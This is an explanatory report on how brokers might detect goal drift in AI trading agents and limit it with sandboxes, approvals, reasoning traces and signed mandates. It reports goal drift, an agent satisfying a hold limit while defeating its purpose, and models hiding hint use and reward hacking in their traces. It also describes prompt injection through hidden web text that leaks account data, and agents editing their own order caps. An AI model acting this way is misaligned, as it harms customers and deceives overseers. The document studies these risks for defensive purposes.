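Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal. If the agent put 80% of the money into such stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers set negative scores to zero.

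All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more forceful prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift substantially.

The agents had more trouble in a second set of tests, where they first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini already drifted after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by holding the wrong stocks than by buying them. A broker that looks only at orders would miss this kind of drift, because an agent that fails to sell a stock places no order.

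Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the text caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the unit of text a model processes, and most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. A long record of past behaviour therefore seems to matter more than length alone. The researchers treat this as suggestive because most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

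Newer models drift much less under this pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with seven models and model variants released in 2025, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted. They measured drift by what the agent held at each point, so an agent with all its money invested and a quarter of it in the wrong stocks would score 0.25.

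The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. A customer who switches to a better model in the middle of a long chat could therefore carry over the old model's drift. However, the effect depends on the task: most of the models recovered fully in a similar test in which they ranked hospital patients.

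In another test, they waited until halfway through a run and then replaced the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, with the opposite one. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. A broker looking for drift would have seen only a steady series of orders, even though the orders should have changed. A customer who typed the change into the chat would probably have more success, since several models followed a contradictory goal in a user message over the system prompt.

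The experiments are good evidence that an agent's own history can make it drift from its assigned goal. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens at a broker, because the agents chose between two opposed goals with a clear right answer and faced far more persistent pressure than a typical customer's agent would. Unlike a broker, the researchers also knew the assigned goal and could sort every stock by whether it fitted.

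### Identical instructions, very different trades

Public trading contests suggest that other customers' agents would be a poor reference for a broker when the instruction is vague. In late 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest named Alpha Arena. All six had the same prompt, market data and goal of making as much profit as possible.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes clear differences in the models' trading styles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so often. Qwen 3 took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six models lost money and that ChatGPT lost 63% of its funds.

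In a later round, eight models traded American technology stocks in four separate competitions. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. In one competition, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes ten models that traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026, each with $100,000 and no prescribed strategy. Their returns ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss, and the number of trades each made ranged from about 200 to more than 1,000.

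These contests were too short to show which model trades best. Luck explains some of the spread in returns, but it is much less likely to explain a ninefold difference in the number of trades. If one customer's agent trades nine times as often as another's, the two agents may be following the same instruction on different models.

The same model can trade differently from one run to the next, because one early difference changes the portfolio, which changes the next decision. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that this can happen even with the setting meant to remove randomness. Small changes in wording matter too. Nof1 found that its models behaved inconsistently when the prompt alternated between "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

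An agent's own past is probably a better baseline for spotting drift than the behaviour of other agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers a second group of 500 to 599 agents, most of which traded with pretend money at live prices. Stable differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, the amount of borrowing behind a trade, partly because users had chosen different settings. A sudden doubling of an agent's borrowing is therefore a stronger sign of drift than borrowing that has always been twice another agent's.

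### When one order is enough

A definite rule makes drift much easier to detect. Suppose the 20/80 customer adds that the agent should rebalance only when ROAR is more than five percentage points away from its 20% target. ROAR then rises a little, so the account holds $240 of ROAR and $800 of HMNI, and ROAR is 23% of the total. If the agent sells $32 of ROAR to get back to 20%, that one order breaks the rule.

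The broker would need to know the customer's rule, and customers may not be able to lodge their strategies with the platform. Even then, the broker would know only that the order did not match the rule. The agent might have drifted or misread the threshold, or the customer might have lowered the threshold to two points that morning.

The broker would also have to check for missing orders. When ROAR reaches 27%, the rule calls for a sale, and an agent that does nothing breaks it just as clearly. To notice this, the broker would have to calculate the gap itself every day instead of waiting for an order to arrive.

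An agent can also satisfy a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. In one of Nof1's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed at most three consecutive "hold" actions. Its reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it issued a command to set a trading plan, then went back to holding. A check that counted consecutive holds would not have flagged this.

Two stated instructions may also conflict. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied had a written strategy and sliders for settings such as trading frequency. At DX Terminal Pro, the frequency slider limited how much a strongly worded strategy could increase trading. In the group's later system, which had the same sliders, the text often overrode the frequency setting. A broker that compared those orders only with the slider would have found a breach, even though the agent was following the user's written strategy.

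### Detecting a shift from 30% to 45%

No single trade can break the instruction to buy solid companies at reasonable prices. The agent bought some fast-rising stocks from the beginning, so another such purchase doesn't show that it has drifted from the strategy. The broker can only check whether these purchases have become more common than chance would explain.

A standard method for this is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which engineers developed to notice when a factory process goes wrong. It gives each trade a score based on how much more likely the trade is at the new rate than at the old one:

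Fast-rising stock: ln(0.45 / 0.30) = +0.405

Any other stock: ln(0.55 / 0.70) = −0.241

The broker adds up the scores as trades arrive. Whenever the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero, so months of normal trading can't hide a later change. While the true rate is 30%, the average score is about −0.05 and the total keeps returning to zero. After the shift to 45%, the average becomes

0.45 × 0.405 − 0.55 × 0.241 ≈ +0.05

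This is the information that one trade provides about the shift, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is very little because many trades would be the same at either rate.

The broker must now choose the total that will trigger an alarm. If it allows an average of one false alarm per 1,000 trades, a safe threshold is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. At that threshold, the trades since the last reset are 1,000 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one. Dividing 6.9 by the unrounded average of 0.0498 gives about 139 trades. At five trades a day, the alarm comes after about 28 trading days. By then the agent has made about 21 more trades in fast-rising stocks than it would have made at the old rate.

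The number of accounts makes this worse, as it does when a broker checks single orders. With 100,000 such accounts, the broker handles 500,000 trades a day, and one false alarm per 1,000 trades means 500 false alarms a day. To cut these to five, the broker can allow only one per 100,000 trades. This raises the threshold to ln(100,000), or about 11.5, and detection then takes about 231 trades, or 46 trading days. The hundredfold cut in false alarms saves the broker's staff a lot of work, but a customer whose agent has drifted waits 18 more trading days for detection.

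| Permitted false alarms | Per day, with 100,000 accounts | Threshold | Trades until detection | Trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 trades | 500 | 6.9 | 139 | 28 |
| 1 per 100,000 trades | 5 | 11.5 | 231 | 46 |

These thresholds are cautious, because they guarantee that false alarms stay within the permitted rate and in practice produce fewer. A broker could run the test on simulated trades and lower the thresholds until false alarms reached the permitted rate. By a closer approximation, drift would then show after about 60 trades, or 12 days, in the first row and about 150 trades, or 30 days, in the second.

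### What the calculation takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the broker knows both rates. It would have to estimate the 30% from the agent's past trades, and 100 trades leave a margin of error of about nine points. If the true rate had always been 39%, the average score would be slightly positive, and the test would eventually raise an alarm about an agent that hadn't changed.

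The broker also doesn't know how far an agent will drift. If the share moves only from 30% to 35%, the average score in this test stays negative and an alarm could take a very long time. A test designed for that smaller shift would need almost 1,200 trades with the first threshold, or about 240 trading days, which is more than eight times as long as it takes to detect a shift three times the size. A test designed for a jump to 90% would detect it after about nine trades.

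The calculation treats each trade as separate evidence, but an agent that buys five fast-rising stocks because of one article it read that morning has made something closer to one decision. If the agent makes one independent decision a day, drift would take 139 days to show instead of 28. Many customers' agents would also trade less than five times a day. At two trades a week, 139 trades take about 16 months.

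A general rally can raise the share even if the agent hasn't changed, because more stocks count as fast-rising. The broker could adjust for this by comparing the agent's share with the share of such stocks in the market on the same day. But the agent's choices also depend on what its software shows it. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in assets on a short list of top gainers, top losers and most-traded assets, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer, the last one listed, 1.75 times as often as the fourth. A developer who lengthened the list of gainers could therefore cause a shift like the one from 30% to 45% without changing the customer's strategy.

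False alarms would also come in clusters. On one day at DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. A broker that expected five false alarms a day might have none for weeks and then hundreds in one afternoon.

When a change affects many accounts at once, the broker can pool the evidence. If an unannounced model update moved 1,000 accounts from 30% to 45% on the same morning, they would together produce 139 trades within the first hour. The broker could detect the change that day, but it couldn't yet tell which accounts had moved, and it would still have to rule out a rally or a popular news story as the cause.

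### Style drift in investment funds

Investors have long had a similar problem with human fund managers. A manager who promises to buy shares in cheap, established companies may gradually move into fast-growing ones, especially when those are doing well. Analysts call this style drift. The investor may end up with more risk than they wanted, or with two funds that now own the same stocks.

Analysts can detect it by examining the fund's holdings. American mutual funds publish theirs regularly, though usually some weeks late. Analysts sort the stocks by measures such as price relative to earnings and compare the mix with earlier reports. They can also work from returns alone, with a method that the economist William Sharpe set out in 1992. It looks for the mix of market indexes that best reproduces the fund's monthly returns:

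Fund return = w₁ × (value index) + w₂ × (growth index) + remainder

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If the best fit was 80% value and 20% growth a few years ago and is now 50% each, the manager has probably changed style. The method typically needs several years of monthly returns, so it is slow to detect a recent change.

A broker has much better data than these analysts because it records every trade and holding immediately, but the analysts have a better standard to judge holdings against, since the fund has published what it intends to do. In the United States, a fund whose name suggests a particular kind of investment must generally keep at least 80% of its assets in that kind. As with the 20/80 rule, one set of holdings can show a breach. When a fund promises only "long-term growth" in its prospectus, analysts face much the same difficulty as a broker with a vague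 instruction.

Funds can also drift without trading. A cheap stock that triples in price may no longer be cheap, and it makes up more of the portfolio. ROAR grew from 20% to 27% of the customer's account this way, without any orders. A broker should therefore test what the agent holds as well as what it trades, especially since the simulated fund managers drifted most by failing to sell.

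## How far can a sandbox contain what the platform cannot see?

Drift that takes 28 trading days to detect is less worrying if the agent has only $2,000 to trade with. Suppose the customer puts that amount in a separate account and the broker rejects any order from the agent that would use other money. As long as the agent can't borrow, the customer can lose no more than $2,000. This limit holds whether the agent drifted, acted on false information, followed instructions in hidden text or misunderstood the request, and the broker doesn't have to find out which. Software engineers call a bounded space like this a sandbox.

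### What the brokers restrict

Robinhood relies mostly on confining an outside agent's trades to a dedicated account. Inskip (2026) compared seven brokers in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* by connecting funded accounts to AI models. She reports that Robinhood has no cap on order size and no way to restrict the agent to chosen shares. If the customer wants $50 of ROAR and the agent misreads the amount, it could spend the account's entire balance on ROAR.

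Interactive Brokers restricts more in its Autonomous Trading mode. According to its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the customer can fund the agent's partition only with cash, not existing shares, and only up to an unstated limit. The agent can trade eligible stocks and stock options, but it can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. The penny-stock ban removes some of the thinly traded shares that suit an attacker best. The broker also says it slows the agent's orders, but not by how much.

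Webull offers two kinds of connection. With its hosted server, the agent prepares an order and the customer confirms it in Webull's app. The local version runs on the customer's computer and can place orders without confirmation. By default, it refuses orders above $10,000 or 1,000 shares, and the customer can add a list of permitted shares or turn trading off.

The dollar cap that Inskip says "the agent cannot exceed" is a line in a configuration file on the customer's computer, next to the account credentials. An agent with permission to edit files, as many coding agents have, might raise the cap or use the credentials to contact Webull directly. A limit is much stronger if the broker stores it and the agent has no function to change it. Another broker, NinjaTrader, warns in its *Safety & Disclosures* that an agent with the right permissions can change the account's risk settings.

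eToro restricts the key that it issues for an agent's sub-portfolio. Its programming interface has permissions for transferring money and withdrawing cryptocurrency, but eToro's *Create Agent Portfolio (v2)* lets this key have only permissions to read and trade. The customer can also set an expiry date and a list of internet addresses from which the key works, so a thief who copied the key to another computer couldn't use it there.

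Schwab is still testing its own connection, and its planned servers would let customers check balances and do research, according to Inskip. However, independent developers have already built MCP servers on Schwab's official trading interface, and agents can place orders through them, though Schwab has not approved any of these servers.

| Connection | Money the agent can trade with | Limits on assets and order size | Speed limit | Approval on the broker's screen | Source |
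|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | A dedicated account | Shares, options and crypto; no order cap | None stated | Optional, off by default | Inskip |
| eToro Agent Portfolios | The amount the customer allocates | No default risk limits | 20 trading requests a minute | No | eToro |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | None until the customer submits a draft | None stated | None stated | Every order | Interactive Brokers |
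| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Cash in a partition | Eligible stocks and stock options; no borrowing or short selling | Yes, rate not stated | Not once activated | Interactive Brokers |
| Webull, hosted | None until the customer confirms an order | Accounts that the customer selects | None stated | Every order | Webull |
| Webull, local | The main account | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default; optional list of shares | None stated | No | Inskip |
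| Schwab pilot | No trading reported | May not move money | Not reported | Not reported | EconoTimes |

A ban on withdrawals is common but not universal. According to Inskip, Public's disclosure for the agents it runs itself lists money transfers among their abilities. Inskip advises customers to check this before activating an agent.

### Does eToro limit its agents or not?

eToro tells customers in its risk notice that it doesn't "apply default risk limits" and that there is "no automatic circuit breaker". Yet when Adoni interviewed Guy Barkat, eToro's director of API partnerships, in June, the article said that agents had a limit on how many orders they could place in a given period.

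eToro's *Rate Limits* allows each key 20 requests a minute to open, close or cancel orders. eToro set this limit for platform stability and fair use, according to the document, not to prevent losses. A key can still make 1,200 requests an hour, far more than almost any customer would want from an agent.

Contrary to the claim in Adoni's article, the limit could slow a runaway agent but would not prevent it from selling off a portfolio. If closing a position takes one request, an agent could sell 20 holdings within a minute. An agent that hits the limit gets an error, and eToro advises developers to have their software wait and try again, so an agent stuck in a loop could carry on at the permitted speed.

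### Which rules can a broker enforce?

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which kinds of rules a monitor can enforce by watching a single run of a program. The monitor checks each step as it happens and can stop the program before a forbidden one. It can't observe what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different input.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach shows at a definite point in the run. Write σ for the run and P for the rule:

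If σ breaks P, some finite beginning of σ already breaks P, whatever happens next.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. An example is "no more than 60 orders an hour", which the broker can enforce by refusing the 61st order. The rule "the agent must eventually rebalance" is not a safety property, because an agent that has waited a month might still rebalance tomorrow. If the customer adds a deadline, the broker can tell when the agent has missed it, but still can't prevent the breach, because blocking orders doesn't make an agent trade.

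The ban on influence from untrusted text also fails Schneider's test, because one record can't show what the agent would have done without the text. Even when a rule passes the test, a monitor can't enforce it without observing the relevant step. For example, "Place no orders after reading an outside web page" is a safety property, but Robinhood doesn't know when the agent reads a page.

All the usual sandbox controls pass the test, which is why a broker can apply them without knowing the agent's reasons.

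| Control | What it bounds | When a breach shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account | The total loss, if the agent can't borrow | An order needs more cash than the account has | The agent loses everything in the account |
| Scoped key | The functions and accounts the agent can use | A call falls outside the key's permissions | The agent misuses a permitted function |
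| List of permitted assets | What the agent can buy | An order names another asset | The agent buys a permitted share for a bad reason |
| Cap on order size | The damage from one order | An order exceeds the cap | The agent places many smaller orders |
| Rate limit | The number of orders in a period | One order too many arrives | The agent places bad orders more slowly |
| Bar on withdrawals | Theft by transfer | A request to move money arrives | The agent loses money by trading |
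| Approval on the broker's screen | Trades the customer hasn't confirmed | An order has no matching confirmation | The customer approves a mistake |
| Stop button | Orders placed after the customer stops the agent | A call arrives with a cancelled token | Earlier orders and holdings remain |

None of these rules covers the customer's strategy. Robinhood can't tell from its records exactly when an agent has broken an instruction like "Buy solid companies at reasonable prices", so it can enforce only rough limits around what the customer wants.

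### How to lose 10% in a day without breaking a rule

Suppose an agent trades from a $2,000 account with limits of $500 per order and 60 orders an hour. It gets stuck in a loop, repeatedly buying $500 of a permitted share and selling it. The broker charges no commission, but the price at which customers can buy is normally slightly higher than the price at which they can sell. If the agent buys at $10.01 and sells at $9.99, it loses about 0.2%, or $1, each time it goes through the loop.

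Sixty orders make 30 such round trips:

30 × $500 × 0.002 = $30 an hour

$30 × 6.5 hours = $195 in a trading day

The account loses nearly 10% in one day even if the share price never changes. Every order uses the right account and key, is for a permitted share, and stays within the size cap and rate limit. If nobody intervenes, the account falls below $500 on the eighth trading day, and the agent can no longer place a full-sized order.

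Tightening either limit reduces the loss in proportion. With a cap of $250, the agent would lose $97.50 a day. With eToro's limit of 20 requests a minute, and the same order size and trading cost, it could lose $600 an hour.

The calculation assumes the agent can immediately reuse the proceeds of each sale. In an ordinary American cash account, a sale takes one business day to settle, and brokers usually restrict customers from reselling shares bought with unsettled money. With $2,000 of settled cash, the agent could make only four round trips a day, at a cost of $4. This older restriction, which has nothing to do with AI, would protect the customer far more than the cap on order size.

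A broker could get a similar effect by capping total daily purchases. A $2,000 cap would also limit the cost to $4. The broker could instead block new purchases once the account had lost 5% in a day, which would stop the loop after three hours and 20 minutes. Both limits are safety properties, so Schneider's result does not rule out enforcing them, but the brokers in the comparison include neither in the default limits they publish for outside agents.

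The purchase cap and the loss limit are hard to set. A customer who wants frequent trading would soon reach the cap, and a general fall in the market could trigger the loss limit on a day when the customer wanted the agent to buy. The broker doesn't know the customer's strategy, so the customer would probably have to set both limits.

### What does the customer's approval catch?

Approval is the only control that lets the customer compare an order, before the trade, with what they meant. If the customer asked for $80 of ROAR and the agent drafted an order for $800, the customer can reject it. They can also reject an order for the wrong share, a duplicate order, or a sale of ROAR they never wanted.

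Asking the customer to confirm an order works best on the broker's own screen. If this happens in the chat, the agent may describe the order wrongly or misread the customer's answer. At Interactive Brokers and on Webull's hosted server, the customer reads the order that will go to the market.

A technical confirmation can look like approval without involving a person. At the broker tastytrade, an agent must simulate an order before placing it. The simulation gives the agent a token that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so the agent can't simulate buying one share and then buy 1,000. But the agent obtains and uses the token, and tastytrade says this isn't human approval.

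Robinhood advertises approvals as "turned on by default", but Inskip found this to be true only of the agents it runs itself.

A customer can also catch bad reasoning, but needs enough knowledge to recognise it. Inskip told Claude she expected an oil fund to reach $140 within two weeks and asked it to draft an options trade at Interactive Brokers. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it would give her "an extra week of time for the same cost". But if the fund reached $140 the day before the earlier expiry, the later trade would be worth about $6.30, compared with $8.30 for the earlier one. Inskip has 15 years of experience in the industry, but many customers would have approved the order because it was properly formed and matched their request.

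Approval is weaker against false news, because the customer may believe the same story. It is also weak against drift, because each purchase of a fast-rising stock can look reasonable by itself. A customer who approves these purchases one at a time may not notice that they have gone from 30% to 45% of trades.

### Too many orders to read

Customers may stop reading carefully if an agent asks for approval too often. One reader of *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026), an article on Interactive Brokers' website, had used Claude to set up a portfolio of 42 stocks and asked for one button to submit all the trades instead of having to click on each. This is only one comment, but the request is understandable. The agent in the loop would place 390 orders in a day, and approving them at ten seconds each would take 65 minutes.

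Staying attentive is even harder when mistakes are rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 orders in a million are bad. A customer who approves five orders each working day would see a bad one about every 80 years. Nobody has published the real rate, and it may be much higher, but a customer who has approved hundreds of good orders will expect the next one to be good.

Approving all 42 trades with one button may work as well as approving each one separately. A single screen could show the total cost and list the largest orders first, which might make an extra zero easier to spot. The broker could also ask for approval only on unusual orders, such as one that uses a fifth of the account. Robinhood says certain trades may need approval even when the customer has turned the approval setting off. Asking only about unusual orders lets the customer concentrate on risky ones, but a manipulated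 order that looks ordinary would go through without the customer's approval.

Before a customer can use Autonomous Trading, Interactive Brokers requires them to approve and execute at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks, each worth $100 or more according to Inskip. This is a weak test of the agent's reliability, though it gives the customer some experience with the agent. An agent that got one trade in ten wrong would still have about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. The requirement counts trades that the customer executed, so drafts they rejected may not count against the agent. The broker plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative, which would presumably test the customer.

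The Bank of England has doubted that human approval suits fast trading, since a person can't review orders as fast as a trading program sends them. Many customers' agents are much slower, and a portfolio that rebalances once a month loses little by waiting an hour for approval. A limit price also protects a customer who approves late, because the order trades at that price or better, or not at all.

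Requiring approval prevents unwanted trades, but it can also delay wanted ones or cause the customer to miss them. In one of Interactive Brokers' sample requests, a customer tells the agent to close any stock position that falls 15% below what the customer paid. If the agent needs approval and the customer is asleep, the loss may be much larger by morning, which would defeat the purpose of the instruction.

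### What happens when the customer stops the agent

Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. In the loop example, a customer who noticed and disconnected the agent after an hour would lose $30 instead of $195. But Robinhood warns that AI strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

A customer can stop an agent more safely by cancelling its token at the broker than by disconnecting it in the agent application. NinjaTrader says that removing its server from the application immediately ends the agent's ability to act. That is enough if the application works properly and no other program has a copy of the credentials. Once the customer cancels the token, the broker rejects further calls even if the application malfunctions.

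At Interactive Brokers, revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel orders the broker has already accepted that are still waiting or only partly filled. In Autonomous Trading, these orders expire at the end of the day, so the remaining risk is brief. It can still be large, because an agent with $2,000 could have committed the full amount just before the customer revoked its access.

Cancelling every waiting order could also harm the customer, because some may be there to protect them, such as an instruction to sell HMNI if it falls below $9. tastytrade warns that cancelling such an order changes the customer's risk immediately. A stop button can also leave the agent's task half done. If the 20/80 agent has sold $80 of ROAR but not yet bought HMNI, the customer is left with $80 in cash and has to decide what to do with it.

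### What lies outside the sandbox

The separate account limits an outside agent's trading, but at Robinhood the agent can still read all of the customer's accounts, including the account numbers. Suppose an attacker hides text on a web page instructing the agent to copy this information into a form on the same page. Robinhood would receive ordinary requests for account data, but the agent would send the data to the attacker without going through Robinhood. The customer would lose no money from the sandbox, and trading limits would not prevent the leak.

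Robinhood could prevent this only by giving the agent less to read. Webull lets the customer choose which accounts and which kinds of information to share. Inskip found that each authorisation at Interactive Brokers covers one account, although the broker's British page includes "linked accounts" in the information an AI model can read. Narrower access has a drawback for the customer, because an agent that can't see a retirement account full of Microsoft shares may buy more Microsoft in the sandbox.

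An agent can also affect other people without placing an order. Webull's hosted server has functions that publish posts and comments under the customer's name. Webull classes these functions as "Non-Trading", and its app requires confirmation only for orders. A manipulated agent could therefore recommend HMNI to other investors. Other customers' agents can read such posts through Webull's server, so a false story could spread from one agent to another, though no one has reported a case at Webull.

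The funded amount limits what one customer can lose, but not the effect of many agents acting together. If 10,000 agents each buy $200 of HMNI, they spend $2 million, which could push up the price of a thinly traded share considerably. If the price then falls back and each customer loses $40, that is only 2% of a $2,000 account, and few people would complain. Together, the customers have lost $400,000, part of which may have gone to whoever started the false story.

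A broker can respond by applying a limit to all its agents together. It could pause agents' purchases of HMNI once they total $50,000 in a day. This limit is again a safety property, and the run is now the combined record of all the accounts. Brokers already have to run some checks on orders before they reach the market. But the pause would also block customers with good reasons to buy, and the broker couldn't count purchases by agents at other brokers.

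These limits apply only when the agent uses the connection the broker built for it. Interactive Brokers warns customers that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives the agent full control of the account without any limits. Taken literally, the warning contradicts the broker's description of the partition, so it probably refers to agents that log in as the customer. A customer who wants to trade Canadian stocks, which Autonomous Trading excludes, could give a browser agent the password and bypass the sandbox.

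## Could the platform be given the reasons, and could it rely on them?

A sandbox limits what the customer can lose, but the broker still can't tell a good sale of ROAR from a bad one. The broker would know more if the agent gave a reason with each order, if the application passed on the model's reasoning trace, if the customer signed a record of what the agent may do, or if the broker ran the agent itself.

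### A reason with every order

A text field is the easiest of these to add. Robinhood could make "reason" a required field in place_equity_order, and the model would fill it in as it does the share symbol and the amount. For the ROAR sale, the agent might write "ROAR has dropped to eleventh on the dividend list" or "customer needs $300 for a car repair".

The field would help most with agents that are honest but misinformed. If 400 agents sell ROAR within ten minutes and most of them write that the auditor has resigned, the broker knows which story to check. The broker can also check some reasons against its own records. If an agent tries to sell all the ROAR in an account and writes "rebalancing to 20/80", the broker could hold the order because it contradicts the reason.

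The field helps much less if the agent has misunderstood the customer. An agent that reads $80 as $800 will write that the customer asked for $800. Before DX Terminal Pro, agents invented rules that a broker could easily have mistaken for the customers' own.

Someone who hides instructions for an agent on a web page can also tell it what reason to give, such as "monthly rebalancing". Suppose, as before, that one such sale in 10,000 follows an injected instruction, and that half of the attackers also supply an innocent reason. If nearly all honest sales come with an innocent reason too, seeing such a reason lowers the chance of an injection only from one in 10,000 to about one in 20,000.

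Databricks' *Permission isn't purpose* raises the same objection to letting agents declare their own purpose while they run, since injected text could lead the model to declare a very broad one. In the system it describes, the agent may draft the purpose, but a person approves it. For agents that run unattended, the owner sets the purpose in advance.

### Sharing the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace may reveal more than a reason written for the broker, because the model produces it while working out what to do. Monitors that read traces have caught more misconduct than monitors that saw only actions. But a trace can leave out what decided the answer.

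*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could score points by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It did so on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of its traces.

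METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests later in 2025 with hints that took several steps of reasoning to use. The traces almost always showed the model using the hint. This suggests that a trace is most reliable when the model has to write out its work to reach the answer.

For a broker, the two results suggest that an agent's trace will explain some trades better than others. An agent has to calculate two amounts to rebalance to 20/80, so its trace will probably show where they came from. Obeying a hidden instruction to "sell ROAR" takes hardly any reasoning, so the trace may leave the instruction out, just as the models often failed to mention simple hints.

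Acting on traces may also make them less informative. In another experiment from 2025, OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its trace. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A broker that rejected orders because of their traces would give developers a reason to make the traces look acceptable, even though the broker wouldn't be training the model.

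The trace might also not be genuine, since it would reach the broker through the agent application, and a customer who wrote that application could edit it. The model provider could sign the trace to prevent this, but the signature would show only that the model produced the text, not that the text was complete. A trace that mentions hidden instructions is therefore a good reason to stop an order, but one that doesn't mention any is fairly weak evidence that the customer wanted the order.

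### What the customer can sign

A signed record sets out what the customer wants before the agent reads anything that might mislead it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, use such records for shopping. Both companies have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, as a starting point for shared specifications.

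In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent turns the customer's request into a draft mandate. The customer reads and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. If the customer won't be present for the purchase, the mandate is "open", meaning it contains limits instead of a final basket and price. The agent later adds a "closed" mandate with the actual purchase and signs it with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and whether the purchase is within the limits.

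AP2's *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate* define the limits a customer can set. The last column shows how a broker might use them for the 20/80 customer, although AP2 was designed for shops.

| Field in the open mandates | What it limits | In the 20/80 example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants and payees | Who can sell and who can receive the money | The broker |
| Line items | Acceptable products and the quantity of each | ROAR and HMNI, with a number of shares |
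| Amount range | The size of one payment | Up to $800 |
| Budget | The total of all payments | $1,000 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent can pay, and how many times | Monthly, at most 12 times |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates | This year |
| Payment instruments and initiation services | Which card or account pays, and through which service | Cash in the agent's account |
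| Reference | Which purchase the payment belongs to | The mandate that lists ROAR and HMNI |
| Agent's key and expiry time | Which agent can use the mandate, and until when | The customer's agent, for as short a time as the task allows |

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), still a draft, spreads similar information over three layers. The first lasts about a year and links the customer's card to a key on the customer's device. The second contains the customer's limits and the agent's key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the third for each purchase, and it expires after about five minutes. Because the second layer lasts at most 30 days, a customer who wanted to rebalance every three months would have to sign new limits each time.

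Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the record "captures the consumer's specific instructions". One of his examples is an agent that buys an item in the right size. But under Mastercard's specification, software enforces limits such as the amount, payee and merchant, while size, colour and brand are included only for information. A purchase in the wrong size could therefore pass the software's checks unless the customer had signed for an exact product code.

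### Would a signature catch a bad 20/80 order?

The existing fields don't suit the 20/80 instruction well. Suppose ROAR costs $20 and HMNI $10 when the customer signs, so the mandate lists 10 shares of ROAR and 80 of HMNI. If ROAR falls to $16 before the agent buys, 10 shares make up only 16% of the $1,000, so the agent misses the 20% target even though it followed the mandate.

AP2 adds up everything the agent has spent, and the first two purchases use up the whole $1,000 budget. When the agent needs to buy $80 of HMNI some weeks later, the broker would have to refuse, even though the agent has just raised the $80 by selling ROAR. The mandates also have no field for the sale, because they authorise only purchases. A $2,000 budget would leave room for rebalancing and would stop the runaway loop described earlier once it had made four $500 purchases.

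AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits if they define the fields and the method for checking them. A broker could therefore add one for portfolio shares. Let t be a stock's target share of the account, w its share before an order and w′ its share afterwards. If the customer wants to rebalance only when a stock is more than five percentage points off target, the broker could accept an order when

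|w − t| > 0.05 and |w′ − t| ≤ 0.01.

The second condition allows one point for rounding. The broker has the holdings and prices it needs to check both.

| What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Hidden text leads the agent to sell all its ROAR | Refused, because ROAR would fall to 0% |
| The agent sells $32 of ROAR when ROAR is at 23% | Refused, because ROAR is only three points off target |
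| The agent buys a third stock | Refused, because the stock has no target |
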